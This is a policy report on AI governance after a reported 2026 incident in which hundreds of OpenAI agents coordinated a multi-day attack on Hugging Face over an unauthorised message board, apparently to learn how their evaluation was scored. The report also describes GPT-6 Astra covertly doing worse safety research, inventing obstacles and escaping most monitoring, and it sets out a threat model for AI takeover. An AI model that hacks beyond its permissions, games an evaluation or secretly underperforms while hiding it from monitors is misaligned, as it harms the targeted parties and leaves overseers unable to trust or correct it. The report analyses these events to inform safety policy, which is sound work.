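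Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face lasting several days through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly. Until then, people had thought only one or two agents were responsible. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

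Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. More capable agents might hide such an attack, or do irreversible damage before anyone noticed. Even in July, weeks passed before the public learned how many agents had taken part.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It is much stronger evidence of what agents will try to do than of how much harm they can cause. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but not a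 catastrophe as this report uses the term for AI.

### What the chief executives asked for

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Besides the break-in, he pointed to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He said this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He wanted companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

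His plan had three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this, because competition law might forbid such a deal. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

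ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements Amodei had in mind, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release. Or they could set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with a deterrent.

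Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything. Berkowitz notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

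The agreement was therefore narrower than the headlines suggested. Altman and Amodei both made a firm promise about evaluators, who can report what a company does but cannot slow it down. Limits on progress depended on rivals and governments. Anthropic also asked the American government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China. It wanted the government to require tests of the most advanced models and to have the power to block unsafe ones.

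Some critics distrusted the call for a slowdown because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position does benefit the leader. That is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, as Amodei's proposals for a law would partly do, but it has no bearing on whether AI is moving too fast.

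### The White House's answer

President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown because his administration did not want the United States to lose its advantage over China. Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Washington dismissed the alarm as a hoax. In the same month, leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for practical solutions.

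On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The companies agreed to four layers of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by independent boards, but did not agree to limit the speed of development. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only a start.

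The accord mentions future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. The American government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither step slows AI development, but the hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Lotz adds that power in Washington will soon shift and that demands for new restrictions are growing, so the political limits of September may not last.

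### What had changed by December

Amodei listed Anthropic's own steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). METR's evaluators had started work inside the company. Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Parekh reports that Anthropic was moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security work, besides the dozens already moved. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until it could detect misuse better.

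Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

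The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer of a 14-day wait for each generation of models so small that it nearly left him speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations will come between the take-off of self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop it. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the time Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

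Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 90-day wait they would still do 60 days' worth of work at the new pace, so the wait would set them back only 30 days. Six such waits would delay AI by about six months, and six 14-day waits by four weeks. Three 90-day waits would use up a three-month lead if no rival waited. This helps explain why Amodei wants a law for the longer period, but even the law might delay AI less than he hopes.

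Companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that it scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability on one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point rise would normally take a little over four months.

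The warning changed what executives said within weeks and led Anthropic to take some costly steps within three months, but it had not visibly slowed progress. Progress might have been faster without it, and Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Fable 5.2 before September, so the next year will be a fairer test. If the best score keeps rising at its old rate, it will reach about 188 in November 2027. A score well below that would suggest a real slowdown, but only if outside evaluators can see unreleased models, because a pause on releases could flatten the public index while private progress continued.

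### Six warning indicators

The Epoch index measures speed, but no score on it marks the point where AI becomes dangerous. METR's task-length measure comes closer to marking that point. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The best models now complete so many of the tasks that the measure has saturated. If a model succeeds at nearly everything up to a day's work, its true limit could be two days or two months, and that difference greatly affects how soon AI can do research alone.

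The most troubling new evidence on alignment came from *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 4 November. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared the model's work on matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the other, and did not admit that its safety work was worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

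If that ratio held in real research, eight months of the model's safety work would produce only what five months should have, while its capabilities work would be unaffected. This matters for any plan that relies on AI to help solve alignment, including Plan A and the plan to spend a short lead on safety.

The result is somewhat less sinister because the drop went along with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. But the model did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The difference grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI could not find the exact cause, so it cannot be sure that the next model will be better.

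The table gives the position in early December 2026. The last column proposes a reading at which each option would stop being safe.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Option it bears on | Reading that would make the option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until AI research is automated | Kokotajlo's median forecast is the end of 2028; AI help already makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast | Continuing for now and slowing later | Less time left than a slowdown takes to arrange |
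| Time an agreement needs | One to two years for monitoring equipment, plus negotiations | Verified agreement | Longer than the time until AI research is automated |
| Evidence on alignment | GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse safety work, and OpenAI does not know exactly why | Using AI to solve alignment during a race or a short delay | The same fault in the next model, or monitors that still miss it |
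| Reliability of the tests | METR's task-length measure has saturated, and OpenAI's monitors missed most of the covert behaviour | Building until a test shows danger | Tests that cannot rule out a dangerous ability before developers use the model for research |
| Rivals' distance from the leader | Usually a few months between American companies, and 6 to 12 months between the United States and China | Slowing alone | A lead shorter than the delay that safety work needs |
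| Whether progress can be reversed | Companies can hold back unreleased models, but cannot recall copies that others have | Going ahead now and stopping later if necessary | A model able to automate AI research that anyone can download or has stolen |

According to The Straits Times, the nearly doubled pace comes from METR's November findings. It is close to the level at which a model counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, although the policy's baseline is the pace of 2018 to 2024.

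About 25 months remain until the end of 2028. If the equipment for verifying an agreement takes 12 to 24 months to develop, governments have one to 13 months to start the work. Kokotajlo's date is a median, so by his forecast even an agreement that took effect at the end of 2028 would come too late about half the time. Governments can gain time by developing the equipment before they agree on how to use it.

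A slowdown by one company alone looks worse. GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 by 17 November, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had much of a lead over the other. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a lead of many years.

The tests may already fall short of the standard in the table. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report also suggest that the tests fall short. Reversibility depends on security, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the stored numbers that contain what it has learned, has the model whatever its developer later decides. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights.

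### How much an alarm should change

Suppose that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the current course is dangerous. A warning sign then appears that would show up in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones. The new probability is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 31%

The probability of danger has roughly tripled, but the current course is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. In 100 such situations, the sign would appear 26 times, and 18 of those would be false alarms. If the sign did not appear, the probability of danger would fall to 2.7%.

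A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability from 31% to 64%, but only if the two were independent. If the second sign always accompanied the first, it would not raise the probability any further. Several incidents with similarly trained agents fall between these cases, because they are partly the same evidence.

People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about how alarming the July break-in is. Amodei writes that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. One person might take this to mean that the fault is widespread, which makes the break-in more alarming, while another might conclude that such incidents are a normal part of testing immature systems. If they would occur in 60% of safe cases, the break-in would raise the 10% to only 13%. The two could make progress by writing down, before the next incident, how often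 they expect one if things are going well.

A warning sign matters most for precautions that would themselves do moderate harm. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe. If the sign has appeared, the risk is 31% and the precaution removes about 15 percentage points. If the sign has not appeared, it removes about 1.4 points. A precaution that does less than 1.4% as much harm as a catastrophe is therefore worth taking without waiting for the sign, and one that does more than 15% as much is not worth taking even after the sign appears. The decision should depend on the sign only between those limits.

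All of this assumes that the precaution will still work when the warning sign appears. If by then it would remove only a tenth of the danger, acting after the alarm would prevent about 3 percentage points of risk, compared with 5 if people had acted at the beginning, when they thought the danger was only 10%. The case for acting would then be weaker even though the evidence of danger was stronger. In the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2040*, leaders often changed course after an alarming incident, but usually too late.

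### If the answers come too late

Geoffrey Irving, who proposed a trial pause by a leading company, thinks waiting for the evidence is hopeless. He has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

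Irving argues that an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning together with other agents. Companies deliberately train for abilities close to all four. The break-in showed two of them, hacking and coordination, at a level that people could still contain. Whether a system with all four would turn against people depends on questions about its motives that experts have disputed for years. Irving expects no answer until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

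The 50% figure is the weakest part of Irving's argument. He says he isn't claiming precision and uses the number to show that the fundamental debates remain open. But two people who both consider those debates open could reasonably choose 10% and 50%. His case for acting early holds even at 10%, because a precaution that stops working after the alarm is better taken before it.

A harder problem for Irving is what a pause would achieve. If the decisive questions have no answer until AI is too powerful to stop, researchers could pause for years and still not know whether it was safe to resume. Amodei is more hopeful and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Recent events partly support him, since researchers learned about coordinated attacks and covert underperformance from systems that people could still shut down. But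 they cannot yet know whether a fix that works on these systems will work on one that understands its overseers better than they understand it. A year or two of research could be enough if Amodei is right, but if Irving is right about the evidence, a pause would have to last until people found a way to answer the decisive questions without first building the dangerous system.

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The history of OpenAI's own danger threshold gives his argument some support. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly dismantled the team that judged whether its models crossed such thresholds, just after its announcement about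 critical hacking abilities. The warning had an effect, since OpenAI also said in August that it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. But by mid-November a newer version of Astra was among the strongest public models in the world.

If one serious warning produces promises and a short delay, a second may do little more, and governments that wait for it will have lost the time in between. But an early ban also has to be effective, and a worldwide ban needs verification equipment that nobody has finished developing. Miotti's argument is therefore strongest as a reason to start preparing now.

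### The costs of acting early

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

The report's first edition, from January 2025, described two partial solutions. Governments or companies can decide in advance that certain evidence of danger will trigger certain safeguards, or they can make developers show that a model is safe before releasing it. When tests are unreliable, a trigger lets development continue if a test misses a danger, whereas a requirement to prove safety stops developers if a test is inconclusive, perhaps for no good reason. Because METR's measure is saturated and monitors miss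 covert behaviour, triggers are likely to fire late or not at all. Amodei's proposed law would use parts of both approaches. Independent testers could block a model's release or its training, and thresholds would hold back models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer.

Acting early could delay the benefits of AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay postponed cures that would save 10 million lives. That is about 0.12% of the people now alive, so the delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. This estimate leaves out future generations and the other benefits of AI. By this measure, even a small reduction in extinction risk could justify a delay, but millions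 more people would die if the delay didn't reduce the risk at all.

The time gained from a pause can also be wasted. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could barely act or deceive. Studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about alignment research, but governments could have used those years to develop ways of monitoring chips and to write laws, neither of which required more capable models.

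A false alarm may also make people ignore the next warning, as officials feared after the swine flu programme of 1976. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, suggests judging AI by the standards of aviation. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he told the Associated Press. Aviation regulators can ground one type of aircraft after a serious accident while the rest keep flying, and lift the order once engineers have fixed the fault. Passengers don't think the regulator was foolish to ground the aircraft, even if the fault turns out to be minor.

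Companies could respond similarly to AI incidents, by withdrawing one model from research or from unsupervised tasks until outsiders have checked it. That would disrupt their work much less than stopping all development, so they could do it even after an alarm that was probably false. It would work only while they could still withdraw the model and their evaluators could tell when it was safe to use again.
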